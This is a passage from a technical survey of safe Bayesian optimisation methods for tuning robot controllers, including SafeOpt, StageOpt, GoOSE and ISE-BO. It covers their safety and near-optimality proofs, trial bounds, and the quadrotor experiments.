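At the seed, the mean is 0.990 and the standard deviation is 0.0995. In the earlier example, the multiplier of Berkenkamp and colleagues was about 3.5 for a norm bound of B = 2, so the lower bound is 0.642. The same norm bound gives the Lipschitz constant L = B/ℓ = 10. One measurement is therefore enough to certify every setting within 0.642/10 = 0.064 of the seed as safe.

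One can also do without L and accept a setting when the lower edge of its own band is at or above zero. The condition is then k(r)/1.01 ≥ β^(1/2) σ(r), and the two rules give these safe distances:

| Rule | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Band alone | 0.092 | 0.052 |
| Lipschitz rule, L = 10 | 0.079 | 0.064 |

The Lipschitz rule subtracts 10 per unit of distance, starting at the seed. The lower edge of the band is nearly flat at the seed and then steepens, falling by about 17 per unit at a distance of 0.05 if the multiplier is 3.5. The test without L therefore accepts settings further from the seed when the band is narrow, while the Lipschitz test reaches further when it is wide. Sui and colleagues had already suggested in 2015 that the algorithm could accept a setting that passes either test. Their bound on the number of trials then gets worse, because it grows with the total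 number of candidates instead of the number reachable from the seed.

With the Lipschitz rule and a multiplier of 3.5, the band is 0.70 wide at the seed and 2.28 wide at the edge of the safe set, so the second trial takes place at the edge. The model's own band there runs from −0.20 to 2.08, so only the Lipschitz constant supports treating the setting as safe. If the robot measures 1 again, the safe set grows on that side from 0.064 to about 0.13. If it measures 0.6, the edge moves only to about 0.09. The steps get shorter as the function approaches zero, so the search slows down where an error would be serious.

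### Tests on random functions and recorded data

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB and Safe-UCB. GP-UCB, developed by Srinivas and colleagues, tries the setting with the highest upper bound on its return and ignores safety. Safe-UCB applies the same rule only within the safe set.

The SafeOpt experiments compared SafeOpt, Safe-UCB and GP-UCB on 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process on a 50 × 50 grid of settings, with 100 random safe seeds per function. Over 100 trials, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely tried a setting below the threshold, while GP-UCB did so repeatedly. On average, SafeOpt ended with a smaller regret than Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it never tried low-return settings at the boundary that would have enlarged the safe set.

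This test fits the Bayesian reading of the guarantee better than it fits the paper's theorem, which is about a fixed function. A typical draw on this grid has an RKHS norm of about 50. For that norm, the theorem's formula gives a multiplier above 70, which is too large for any useful search.

The other two tests used recorded data. In the first, the algorithms recommended films using ratings from 943 users, with the average rating as the threshold. For one user, SafeOpt's first four suggestions all scored above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth fell below it. In the second, the algorithms chose electrode positions for stimulating the spinal cord of injured rats, where poor positions are often painful. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable positions, while GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe one. But Sui and colleagues had fitted the kernel to 351 recorded stimulations, and an experimenter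 with a new patient or machine would not have such data.

### Two gains and thirty flights

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to run the method on a real robot. They tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor. At each time step the controller computes the desired pitch angle

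u = k_1 (x − r) + k_2 ẋ,

where x is the position, r the target position and ẋ the speed. The two gains k_1 and k_2 are the policy parameters. The drone's manufacturer supplied the inner controller that turns the desired angle into motor commands, and its workings were unknown, so the researchers had no accurate model from which to calculate good gains.

In each trial the drone moved one metre sideways and had five seconds to settle. The return penalised position error, speed, tilt, angular velocity and control effort. The only constraint was that the return should not fall far below that of the starting gains. The threshold had to be somewhat lower than the starting return, because otherwise the starting gains would have no safety margin and the algorithm could not classify any neighbouring gains as safe.

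The grid had 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which are certain to cause a crash. The search started at (−0.4, −0.4), where the drone was stable but slow to reach its target. The first three trials stayed close to this point. Later trials spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best gains. After 30 trials the drone moved quickly and smoothly to its target, and no trial had fallen below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started at (0.1, 0.1), the most uncertain point on the grid, where the controller is unstable.

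The result shows that the method can work on hardware with a few dozen trials. It is weak evidence about the failure probability, since a method that violates safety in half of all sessions would often complete a single session without a violation. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 5% of sessions contain a violation would take 59 consecutive sessions without one.

### A crash within the chosen definition of safety

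Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016) then tuned a nonlinear controller for the same drone. The controller has two parameters, a time constant τ, which is small for an aggressive response, and a damping ratio ζ. This time the return depended only on the root-mean-square tracking error, which measures how far the drone was from its target on average during the five seconds. At first they again defined safety by the return alone.

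The algorithm then classified time constants down to 0.3 as safe, starting from 0.9. Such small values amplify measurement noise, and the drone eventually crashed. The researchers ended the session after this first serious crash. They attribute it to defining safety by tracking error alone, which can stay small while the drone is close to losing control. In the earlier experiment, the return had included tilt, angular velocity and control effort, so a drone that shook violently would have scored badly.

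Their remedy was a separate constraint on the angular velocity ω_x, which rises when the drone oscillates around its target:

g_2(a) = 0.5 rad/s − max |ω_x| over the flight.

With this constraint, the algorithm stopped enlarging the safe set before the set reached the dangerous time constants. It moved towards stronger damping, which allowed a slightly faster response within the limit.

The margin was narrow, because the drone can hardly make the one-metre move with an angular velocity below 0.4 rad/s. That leaves g_2 at 0.1 or less, while the researchers had set the noise level for this constraint to 0.1 and the prior standard deviation to 0.25. With a multiplier of 2, g_2 would have to measure 0.1 in five trials at the same setting before the lower edge of the band rose above zero. Trials at neighbouring settings also help, but exploring under a tight constraint still takes many trials.

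The theorem covers only the constraints that the engineer writes down. A smaller δ or a larger norm bound would not have made the algorithm account for the shaking. In practice, choosing what to measure therefore matters as much to the safety case as the statistics.

### From one flying speed to the next

A robot's best gains may depend on conditions that the optimiser cannot choose, such as the battery level or the task. Berkenkamp and colleagues call such a condition a context, z, and multiply the kernel for the parameters by a kernel for the contexts:

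k((a, i, z), (a′, i′, z′)) = k_a((a, i), (a′, i′)) · k_z(z, z′).

Two results are then strongly correlated only if both the parameters and the contexts are similar. In each iteration, the algorithm treats the current context as fixed and runs the usual steps. The kernel lets it use what it learned in other contexts.

The safety guarantee extends to contexts under the additional assumption that every context that comes up already has at least one known safe setting. If the battery drops to a level with no known safe gains, the drone has to stop and get help from an expert. The version with a shared kernel guarantees safety over all contexts together with probability at least 1 − δ, whereas running a separate copy of the algorithm for each context would add up the copies' failure probabilities. But the shared version's information gain γ_n has to cover all contexts, which makes the bands wider.

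In the experiment, the drone flew a circle with a radius of one metre, and the context was its speed. The tracking error had to stay below 0.2 m and the angular velocity below 0.5 rad/s. The researchers first tuned the controller at 1 m/s. With the starting parameters, the drone lagged behind its moving target and flew too small a circle. With the tuned parameters, it followed the target closely. After that, each trial used the highest speed for which the model already gave safe parameters, so the extra assumption held automatically.

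The speed rose to 1.8 m/s without a violation. Any higher speed would have broken the limit on tracking error. The best parameters also changed, because the aggressive settings that worked best at 1 m/s were unsafe at higher speeds.

The speed had to increase gradually because data from the slow circle contained almost no information about the fastest one. The context kernel had a length-scale of 0.25 m/s. If it had the same Matérn form as the kernel for the parameters, the correlation was 0.85 between results at speeds 0.1 m/s apart, but only 0.03 between results at 1 and 1.8 m/s.

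### Where the experiments left the theorem

For the drone experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues made three changes to the algorithm covered by their main theorem, and each change affects the guarantee differently.

They dropped the Lipschitz constant, because a suitable value is hard to find and the kernel already contains an assumption about smoothness. Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, write that the need for this constant had limited the practical use of SafeOpt. The simplified safe set is

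S_n = S_0 ∪ { a ∈ A : l_n^i(a) ≥ 0 for all i },

where l_n^i is now the lower edge of the current band, without the intersection with earlier ones. The safe set can therefore shrink after a bad measurement, and adding S_0 ensures that it is never empty.

According to Lemma 2 of the 2016 paper, this version keeps the joint safety guarantee for the whole run. The proof is even shorter than before. If the bands hold, then 0 ≤ l_n^i(a) ≤ g_i(a) for every setting outside the seed, and the seed is safe by assumption. The lemma needs one fewer assumption because L no longer appears. However, the proof that the search explores everything it can safely reach no longer holds, and neither does the proof of near-optimality that depends on it.

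Without L, the algorithm also needs another way to recognise expanders. It recomputes the model as if a trial at a had returned the upper bound u_n(a) without noise, then counts how many new settings would become safe. In the one-parameter example with a multiplier of 2, such a result at the edge of the safe set would move that edge from 0.092 to about 0.32. Repeating this for every safe setting takes a lot of computing, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check only settings that are more uncertain than every possible maximiser, in order of decreasing uncertainty, and stop at the first expander. On the drone, each iteration took well under a second on a laptop. However, grids grow quickly with the number of parameters. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 settings and four give 100 million.

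The fixed multiplier of 2 weakens the guarantee more. Lemma 2 requires the multiplier from the theorem, so it does not apply to the flights. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Berkenkamp (2019) limits the earlier remark that a constant multiplier roughly bounds the failure probability per iteration to "the Bayesian setting", where the function is drawn at random from the model. At a given setting, the value of such a function has a 2.3% probability of falling below the lower edge of the confidence interval.

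For a fixed function, the band that Fiedler and colleagues derived does not justify a multiplier of 2 at δ = 0.05, whatever the norm bound B. With λ equal to the noise variance, their multiplier is B plus a noise term that starts at √(2 ln 20) = 2.45 before any data. Even with B = 0, a multiplier of 2 would need δ to be above 13%. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the band with a multiplier of 2 may well have held in every flight, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

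The researchers also chose the kernel settings by hand. For the two gains of the linear controller, they used a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and a length-scale of 0.05, which gave results for gains 0.05 apart a correlation of 0.48. They set the prior standard deviation to 5% and the noise to 10% of the starting controller's performance. They kept these values fixed during the session, although refitting them is common in other uses of Gaussian processes. The algorithm uses the kernel to choose its trials, so the data it collects can lead to a poor fit, and the refitted confidence bands may no longer contain the function.

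Fixing the kernel in advance is compatible with Lemma 2, provided that the norm bound B is valid for that kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend cautious choices, with short length-scales and large variances, which require more trials. But they give no value of B for the drone, and the algorithm never uses one because the multiplier is constant.

For the angular velocity, a finite B may not exist. As the parameters change, the moment of fastest rotation can jump from one part of the flight to another, which gives g_2 a kink like the one in the robot's clearance from the pillar. A function with this kink has no finite norm under this Matérn kernel either, unless its domain is a finite grid.

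## How near-optimality is proved (2015–2016)

SafeOpt needs a second proof, besides the one for safety, to show that the search finds good settings. The global optimum may be unreachable for every safe method, so Sui and colleagues compare the algorithm with the best setting that one could certify as safe if one knew the constraint to within a small error ε.

### The reachable optimum

For any set S of safe settings, Berkenkamp and colleagues define

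R_ε(S) = S ∪ ⋂_i { a ∈ A : g_i(a′) − ε − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0 for some a′ in S }.

This is the algorithm's own Lipschitz rule, except that the true value minus ε replaces the lower bound l_n^i(a′). The allowance ε is necessary because repeated noisy trials narrow down g_i(a′) but never reveal it exactly. Applying R_ε once gives everything that one can certify in a single step from S. Applying it again to the result adds a further step, and because the grid A is finite, the set stops growing after finitely many steps. Its final form, starting from the safe seed, is the reachable set R̄_ε(S_0). The reachable optimum is the best return in it:

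f*_ε = max f(a) over all a in R̄_ε(S_0).

Suppose the robot that drives past the pillar has a single gain with eleven candidate values spaced 0.1 apart, and its clearance changes by at most 2 m per unit of gain. Moving to a neighbouring value can then reduce the clearance by at most 0.2 m.

| Gain | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
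| Clearance (m) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The engineer knows that a gain of 0.2 is safe. The clearance there, less ε = 0.1 m, is 0.4 m, which is enough for two grid steps in either direction. One application of R_ε therefore gives the gains from 0 to 0.4. At 0.4, the clearance less ε is 0.15 m. The clearance could fall by more than that over the next grid step, so the reachable set ends there and f*_ε is 4.

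The gains from 0.7 to 1.0 form a second safe island, with returns of up to 10. The search cannot reach it for any choice of ε. To certify 0.7 from some gain a below 0.6, the clearance at a would have to be at least L times the distance to 0.7. Since 0.6 is closer to a, the same Lipschitz constant would then imply positive clearance at 0.6, but the robot hits the pillar there. With several parameters and one constraint, certifying a′ from a likewise implies that every setting at least as close to a is safe, so a certified step never jumps over an unsafe band. The engineer can tune the second island only by adding one of its gains to the seed. Methods that look for other islands need a different notion of reachability, and *GoSafe* (2021) extends this proof with an adapted operator.

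The benchmark also depends on ε and L. If the clearance were known exactly, the search could reach a gain of 0.5 and a return of 5. The allowance of 0.1 m lowers the benchmark by one unit of return, so a policy within ε of f*_ε can still fall more than ε short of the best return reachable with exact knowledge. With ε = 0.35 m, the reachable set contains only the seed, and f*_ε drops to 2. The same happens if ε stays at 0.1 m and the engineer cautiously assumes L = 6 instead of 2. In both cases the theorem still holds, but it guarantees almost nothing beyond the starting policy.

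Sui and colleagues describe the reachable set as the most that any safe algorithm could certify when the function is known only to within ε, which is true for algorithms that extend safety by the Lipschitz rule alone. A Gaussian process band can sometimes certify settings further away, as in the one-parameter example of the previous section. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* therefore defines its reachable set through the model's posterior, as the settings that the model would classify as safe once enough trials had reduced its uncertainty over the safe set.

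A larger seed is another way to get closer to the true optimum. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that SafeOpt can start from a seed of any size, but its safe set is not guaranteed to include the true optimum. The paper's algorithm, SGP-UCB, is designed to reach that optimum but needs a sufficiently large seed. For linear constraints, the necessary size grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

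### While the safe set stands still

Like the safety proof, this one assumes that all the error bands hold, and its remaining steps involve no further probability.

Because SafeOpt intersects each new band with the earlier ones, upper bounds never rise, lower bounds never fall, and the safe set never shrinks. A session therefore divides into stages, with a new stage beginning each time the safe set grows.

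Within a stage, settings can leave the two candidate sets but cannot join them. For a setting to be a possible maximiser, the upper bound on its return must be at least the best lower bound. That upper bound can only fall, and the best lower bound can only rise. The upper bounds that make a setting an expander can also only fall, and the settings outside the safe set do not change until the stage ends. New candidates can appear when the safe set grows.

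SafeOpt always tries the candidate with the widest band. During a stage, the list of candidates only gets shorter and no band gets wider, so the width at the chosen setting never increases from one trial to the next. The proof uses the information gain to show that this width shrinks, and how fast, with an argument that Srinivas and colleagues developed for GP-UCB.

Let w_j be the width at trial j for the chosen setting and function, and let σ_{j−1} be the model's standard deviation there. The band extends β_j^(1/2) standard deviations to each side, so w_j ≤ 2β_j^(1/2) σ_{j−1}. A trial with a large σ_{j−1} is also informative. Measuring only the chosen function at each trial would give total information of

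½ Σ ln(1 + σ_{j−1}²/σ²), with the sum running over j = 1, …, n.

This total cannot exceed the information gain γ. If the prior variance is at most 1, then σ_{j−1}² lies between 0 and 1, and because the logarithm is concave,

σ_{j−1}² ≤ ln(1 + σ_{j−1}²/σ²) / ln(1 + σ⁻²).

Squaring the widths, adding them up and inserting this inequality gives

w_1² + … + w_n² ≤ C_1 β_n γ_{|I|n}, with C_1 = 8/ln(1 + σ⁻²).

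The 8 is the 4 from squaring 2β^(1/2) times the 2 that cancels the factor ½. Each trial measures |I| = q + 1 functions, so n trials give |I|n measurements. Some intermediate lines in Berkenkamp and colleagues' printed proof have β^(1/2) where β belongs, but the final theorem has the correct β.

The sum of squared widths therefore has an upper limit. If the current stage began at trial n_0, the latest width is the smallest of the stage, so (n − n_0) w_n² is no larger than the sum. Hence

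w_n ≤ √( C_1 β_n γ_{|I|n} / (n − n_0) ).

The chosen setting has the widest band, so this limit applies to every candidate. If the noise level is σ = 0.1 (which gives C_1 = 1.73), the multiplier is 3.5 and the information gain is 10, then every candidate's band is at most 1.46 wide after 100 trials in the same stage. The limit falls to 0.46 after 1,000 trials and to 0.1 after about 21,200.

### From narrow bands to a larger safe set

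Once every candidate's band is at most ε wide, the safe set must either grow or already contain the whole reachable set.

To see why, suppose that S_n is missing a reachable setting. Then at least one missing setting must be a single step away, and so in R_ε(S_n). Otherwise, applying R_ε repeatedly would never add anything to S_n, and since S_n includes the seed, it would already contain everything reachable from the seed.

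Call this missing setting a. By the definition of R_ε, each constraint i has a setting z_i in S_n with g_i(z_i) − ε − L‖z_i − a‖ ≥ 0. The upper bound u_n^i(z_i) is at least as high as the true value, so z_i meets the condition for an expander. Its band is therefore at most ε wide, which puts its lower edge no more than ε below the true value:

l_n^i(z_i) − L‖z_i − a‖ ≥ g_i(z_i) − ε − L‖z_i − a‖ ≥ 0.

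SafeOpt uses this same condition to add settings to the safe set, so the setting a enters at the next update. In the table above, the robot's clearance at a gain of 0.2 is 0.5 m. When the band there is 0.1 m wide, its lower edge is at least 0.4 m, which is enough to certify every gain from 0 to 0.4. The argument works because the same ε appears in the definition of the reachable set and in the width of the bands.

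The safe set can't keep growing indefinitely. Each growth step adds at least one grid setting, and S_n never extends beyond R̄_0(S_0), the set reachable with exact knowledge, because a valid lower bound never exceeds the true value. So at some point a stage must last long enough for all its bands to narrow to ε without any further growth. The safe set then satisfies

R̄_ε(S_0) ⊆ S_n ⊆ R̄_0(S_0).

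For the robot in the table, S_n contains the gains from 0 to 0.4 and possibly 0.5 as well.

The last step concerns the recommended policy â_n, the safe setting with the highest lower bound on its return. Let b be the setting with the highest true return in S_n. Its upper bound is at least f(b), and no other safe setting can have a lower bound above f(b), so b is a possible maximiser and its band is at most ε wide. It follows that

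f(â_n) ≥ l_n^f(â_n) ≥ l_n^f(b) ≥ u_n^f(b) − ε ≥ f(b) − ε ≥ f*_ε − ε.

The second inequality holds because â_n has the highest lower bound, and the last because S_n contains the whole reachable set. Further trials never lower the highest lower bound, so the result still holds if the session continues. The recommended policy's performance may exceed f*_ε, since S_n can include settings outside R̄_ε(S_0).

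### The trial bound

Adding up the stages gives a limit on the number of trials. Berkenkamp and colleagues define n* as the smallest positive integer that satisfies

n* / (β_{n*} γ_{|I|n*}) ≥ C_1 (|R̄_0(S_0)| + 1) / ε².

From trial n* onwards, the recommended policy is within ε of f*_ε. Here β_{n*} is the square of the confidence multiplier at trial n*, γ_{|I|n*} is the information gain from all measurements up to that trial, and |R̄_0(S_0)| is the number of grid settings reachable with exact knowledge. C_1 depends only on the noise level σ. The extra 1 accounts for the final stage, in which the bands narrow but the safe set no longer grows. Sui and colleagues give the same bound for a single function, where |I| = 1.

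With σ = 0.1, ε = 0.1, 100 reachable settings, and the multiplier and information gain fixed at 3.5 and 10, each stage needs up to 21,200 trials. The bound covers 101 such stages, or about 2.1 million trials in total. At five seconds per trial, as in the quadrotor experiments, that would take 124 days of continuous flight. The actual session with two gains took 30 trials, but it used a simplified version of the algorithm for which the optimality proof does not hold.

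Even 2.1 million is too low, because the information gain can't stay at 10 over that many evaluations. If the model treats the return and one constraint as independent, each with unit prior variance, repeating a single setting 2.1 million times already gives an information gain of 19.2. When the information gain and the multiplier grow accordingly, with B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound rises to at least 5.5 million.

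The next table varies one assumption at a time and otherwise keeps the values of the first calculation.

| Change | Trials in the bound |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 million |
| Risk δ = 0.001 instead of 0.05 | 2.4 million |
| Norm bound B = 4 instead of 2 | 5.3 million |
| Information gain 20, with the multiplier adjusted | 5.5 million |
| Accuracy ε = 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 8.6 million |
| 1,000 reachable settings instead of 100 | 21 million |

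Less noise helps surprisingly little through C_1, which only halves when σ falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

### Why the bound is so large

Much of the excess arises because the proof applies the full limit on the sum of squared widths to every stage separately. That limit covers the whole session, so the trials in each stage leave less of it for later stages.

The same lemmas imply a bound of about 21,300 trials, instead of the theorem's 2.1 million. With the multiplier and information gain fixed as before, the chosen candidate's band can be wider than 0.1 in at most about 21,200 trials over the entire session. In any other trial, every candidate's band is at most 0.1 wide, so either the safe set is about to grow or the search has finished. The safe set can grow at most 100 times, which adds at most 100 trials.

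For a small grid, an even simpler count gives a tighter bound. After 49 trials at one setting, the model's standard deviation there is at most 0.0143, so a band of 3.5 standard deviations on each side is no wider than 0.1. The search can therefore choose each of the 100 settings at most 49 times while that setting's band is wider than 0.1. Allowing for growth of the safe set as well, the search finishes within 5,000 trials, provided the multiplier stays at 3.5. This bound is more than 400 times smaller than the theorem's, even though it doesn't use what trials show about neighbouring settings.

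Real sessions are even shorter because a trial of one setting also gives information about its neighbours, and a single trial at the edge of the safe set can add many settings to it at once. Engineers also usually stop long before every candidate's confidence band is as narrow as the theorem requires.

The number of reachable settings is a misleading measure of difficulty. If an engineer tuning two gains halves the grid spacing, the reachable set grows roughly fourfold and the bound becomes about four times larger, even though the machine and its constraint functions haven't changed. Later proofs avoid this problem by working without a grid.

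Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that n* exists because the information gain γ_n grows more slowly than n. This is not enough with their multiplier β_n, which grows in proportion to γ_n once γ_n is large. The left side of the bound then behaves like n/γ_n², which increases without limit only if γ_n grows more slowly than √n. With the improved rate for Matérn kernels, this condition holds only for fewer than 2ν parameters. The kernel used for the quadrotor has ν = 3/2, so the condition holds for two controller gains but not for three.

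Even with two gains, the information gain γ_n grows like n^(2/5), so n/γ_n² grows only like n^(1/5), apart from logarithmic factors. At this rate, halving ε multiplies the bound by about 1,000, compared with 4 in the table, where γ was fixed.

On a finite grid, n* exists whatever the kernel. Sui and colleagues note that the information gain on a grid of |A| settings is at most of order |A| ln(n|A|), so after enough trials it grows only logarithmically. The theorem therefore establishes that the search converges after a finite number of trials. It also shows that a rough kernel, a large norm bound or a small ε makes the task harder. But n* is useless for deciding how many trials to run on a robot that can make only a few dozen.

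### When to stop a session

The rule from the previous section, based on the widths of the candidates' bands, is more useful than n* for deciding when to stop. Sui and colleagues show that once all these bands are at most ε wide, the recommended policy is within ε of f*_ε, however many trials that took.

Before stopping, the engineer should recompute the safe set until it stops growing, which requires no new trials. SafeOpt extends the set by only one Lipschitz step per iteration, so the existing data may already certify more settings than the current set contains. If the new settings include candidates with wide confidence bands, the session has to continue.

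Recent algorithms still use this rule and the same notion of reachability. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, extend SafeOpt to noise with heavier tails than sub-Gaussian noise. Their algorithm stops when the next trial's band is narrower than a chosen threshold. They replace L‖a − a′‖ in the safe and reachable sets with the norm of the constraint function times the kernel distance d_k(a, a′), so the user does not have to specify a separate Lipschitz constant.

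### One failure probability for both guarantees

Safety and near-optimality both depend on the same error bands, so the theorem guarantees them together with probability at least 1 − δ. If each could fail separately with probability δ, the combined guarantee would be only 1 − 2δ.

If a confidence band fails during a session, neither the safety guarantee nor the near-optimality guarantee holds. If only the band on the return is wrong, every trial can still be safe while the algorithm recommends a poor policy. A session without a collision is therefore little evidence that the final gains are close to the reachable optimum.

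The theorem bounds only simple regret, not the average return during the session. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* therefore classes SafeOpt with methods for best-arm identification, which look for the best option without trying to minimise losses along the way. SafeOpt often has to try settings with a low return because they might enlarge the safe set.

With more than one constraint, these trials may never end. A setting counts as an expander if its upper bound on at least one constraint is high enough to certify that constraint at a setting outside the safe set. The proof needs this loose definition because different nearby settings may have to certify different constraints. Suppose that one gain would keep the robot well clear of the pillar but overload its motors. This gain never enters the safe set, but the clearance at neighbouring gains is always high enough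 to certify the clearance constraint there. Those neighbours therefore remain expanders permanently, and SafeOpt-MC tests them again whenever their confidence bands are the widest. If these gains have a low return, the cumulative regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of trials, even long after the recommended policy has come within ε of the reachable optimum.

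## Proofs without a grid, and search beyond the first safe region (2018–2024)

SafeOpt's theorem requires a finite grid of settings and a Lipschitz constant, and it covers only settings that can be reached from the seed through a chain of safe steps. The algorithm can also waste trials on low-return expanders. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers tried to remove these weaknesses one at a time.

### Exploring first and optimising afterwards

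*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, which splits the search into two stages. The first stage ignores the return and tries only expanders, always picking the one with the widest band on a constraint. Once every expander's band is narrower than ε, StageOpt switches to GP-UCB within the safe set.

Unlike SafeOpt, StageOpt never has to compare confidence bands in different units, such as metres and seconds. Its first stage also needs no measurements of the return. In a medical trial, for example, doctors could begin by asking the patient only whether a treatment is comfortable.

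Each stage has its own theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the safe set contains the whole reachable set after a finite number of trials. The bound on this number is SafeOpt's formula for n*, except that the information gain now counts only the measurements of the q constraints. The proof still needs the grid and the Lipschitz constant. The second theorem applies once the expansion is complete. After Y further trials, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one tried setting has a return within ζ of the best in the safe set, provided that

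4√2 · [ B + σ √(2(γ_Y + 1 + ln(1/δ))) ] · √(γ_Y / Y) ≤ ζ.

The number of grid settings does not appear in this bound. The theorem does not identify the good setting, but its proof shows that the band is at most ζ wide at one of the tried settings. It is therefore enough to recommend the setting with the highest lower bound on its return.

With the previous section's values (B = 2, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05, an information gain of 10, 100 reachable settings and an accuracy of 0.1), the bound is 1.1 million trials for expansion and 205,000 for optimisation. With the same multiplier, SafeOpt's bound would also be 1.1 million, but it covers both tasks. Exploring first therefore takes more trials in the worst case. The two theorems can also fail separately, so both are guaranteed to hold only with probability 1 − 2δ. Halving δ restores the 1 − δ guarantee and raises the multiplier only from 2.53 to 2.54.

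In simulations, StageOpt did better than its bounds suggest. Sui and colleagues drew 30 combinations of return and constraint functions on a 25 × 25 grid and ran 100 trials from each of ten safe seeds. StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. However, the constraint functions had a tenth of the return's amplitude, which puts SafeOpt at a disadvantage unless the user rescales the widths. StageOpt ended its first stage when the safe set had not grown for ten trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. This rule is practical but does not guarantee complete expansion.

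Exploring the safe region before optimising can take hundreds of trials, far more than a robot limited to a few dozen could make. In a clinical experiment, researchers used a version of StageOpt to choose electrode patterns for stimulating a tetraplegic patient's spinal cord to improve the patient's grip. The algorithm chose no unsafe pattern in 564 trials over ten weeks. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and its patterns outperformed their own best choice after about 400.

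### Expanding only towards promising settings

Most of StageOpt's first stage is wasted if the best gains lie close to the seed. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, which expands the safe set only when the optimisation requires it. GoOSE is an add-on to an ordinary optimiser that ignores safety, such as GP-UCB.

The optimiser suggests a setting. If the setting is in the safe set, the robot tries it. Otherwise GoOSE runs safe trials at other settings to find out whether the suggestion is safe. Eventually it either adds the suggestion to the safe set or removes it from the optimiser's options, in which case the optimiser suggests another.

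To do this, GoOSE keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic set. The pessimistic set uses the familiar rule l(a) − L·d(a, a′) ≥ 0, repeated until the set stops growing. If each setting in a long chain certifies the next, the whole chain becomes safe in one iteration, whereas SafeOpt needs one iteration per link. The optimistic set contains the settings that could still turn out to be safe, and its rule is

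u(a) − L·d(a, a′) − ε ≥ 0.

The optimiser may choose only from the optimistic set. If the band at a is no wider than ε, then u(a) − ε ≤ l(a), so every setting that passes the optimistic test from a also passes the pessimistic one. Once the relevant bands are this narrow, no suggestion can stay undecided.

To choose its safe trials, GoOSE ranks the uncertain settings outside the safe set, for instance by how short a path through them to the suggestion would be. It finds the highest-ranked setting that a trial could certify immediately, then tries the most uncertain safe setting that could certify it. The distance d is the kernel distance d_k, for which the norm bound B is a valid Lipschitz constant, so in theory the engineer needs B but no separate value for L.

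GoOSE's joint safety guarantee holds for any ranking. Its bound on the number of safety trials has the same form as SafeOpt's and also grows with the number of reachable grid settings, so the worst case is no better. Turchetta and colleagues show that, apart from this limited number of safety trials, the optimiser makes the same choices as if it had known its final set of options from the start. If its average regret would shrink to zero on that set, it still does so with GoOSE. SafeOpt-MC, with its permanent expanders, lacks this regret guarantee.

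The published trial counts come from route planning rather than policy tuning. The task was to find a safe path across a map, and the main comparison was with SMDP, an earlier algorithm that explores without regard to the destination. On 800 random grid worlds, SMDP needed 2.5 times as many samples as GoOSE to find its first path. In 64 scenarios based on terrain maps of Mars, GoOSE needed 30.0% of SMDP's samples, while SEO, a goal-directed method without exploration guarantees, needed 38.4%. The route travelled while exploring had a lower cost with SEO, at 0.7% of SMDP's cost, than with GoOSE, at 12.7%.

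For Bayesian optimisation, Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions, 40 with one parameter and ten with two. GoOSE's average regret fell faster, and the difference was larger with two parameters, where the safe set has a longer boundary to explore. Each function served as both return and constraint. The theorem does not cover these experiments, because they used a fixed multiplier of 3 and left out the Lipschitz constant. The experiments also do not show how many flights GoOSE would need to tune a drone compared with SafeOpt.

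### Choosing trials by what they reveal about safety

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all try the most uncertain setting in a set of candidates, although that setting may reveal little about the safety of others. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* replaces this rule with a direct measure of what a trial would reveal.

For any setting z, the model gives a probability p that z is unsafe. The entropy

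H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

measures the doubt about its safety. It is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69, when p is one half. The algorithm, ISE-BO, scores a possible trial at a by the expected drop in this entropy, taking the z for which the drop is largest:

α(a) = max over z of { H_n(z) − E[ H_{n+1}(z) after a trial at a ] }.

The expectation has no exact formula, so the method replaces the entropy with

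ln 2 · exp( −(μ_n(z)/σ_n(z))² / (π ln 2) ),

for which the expectation can be worked out exactly. The approximation is close. When the mean is two standard deviations above zero, it gives 0.110, while the true entropy is 0.109.

Suppose a setting z just outside the safe set is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Trying a safe setting whose clearance has a correlation of 0.9 with the clearance at z lowers the entropy about whether z is safe by 0.27 on average, if the standard deviation of the measurement noise is half the model's at the tried setting. The average drop is only 0.02 if the correlation is 0.3 and the noise is the same, and 0.05 if the correlation is 0.9 but the noise has twice the model's standard deviation. SafeOpt would rank the three trials equally if all were expanders with equally wide bands.

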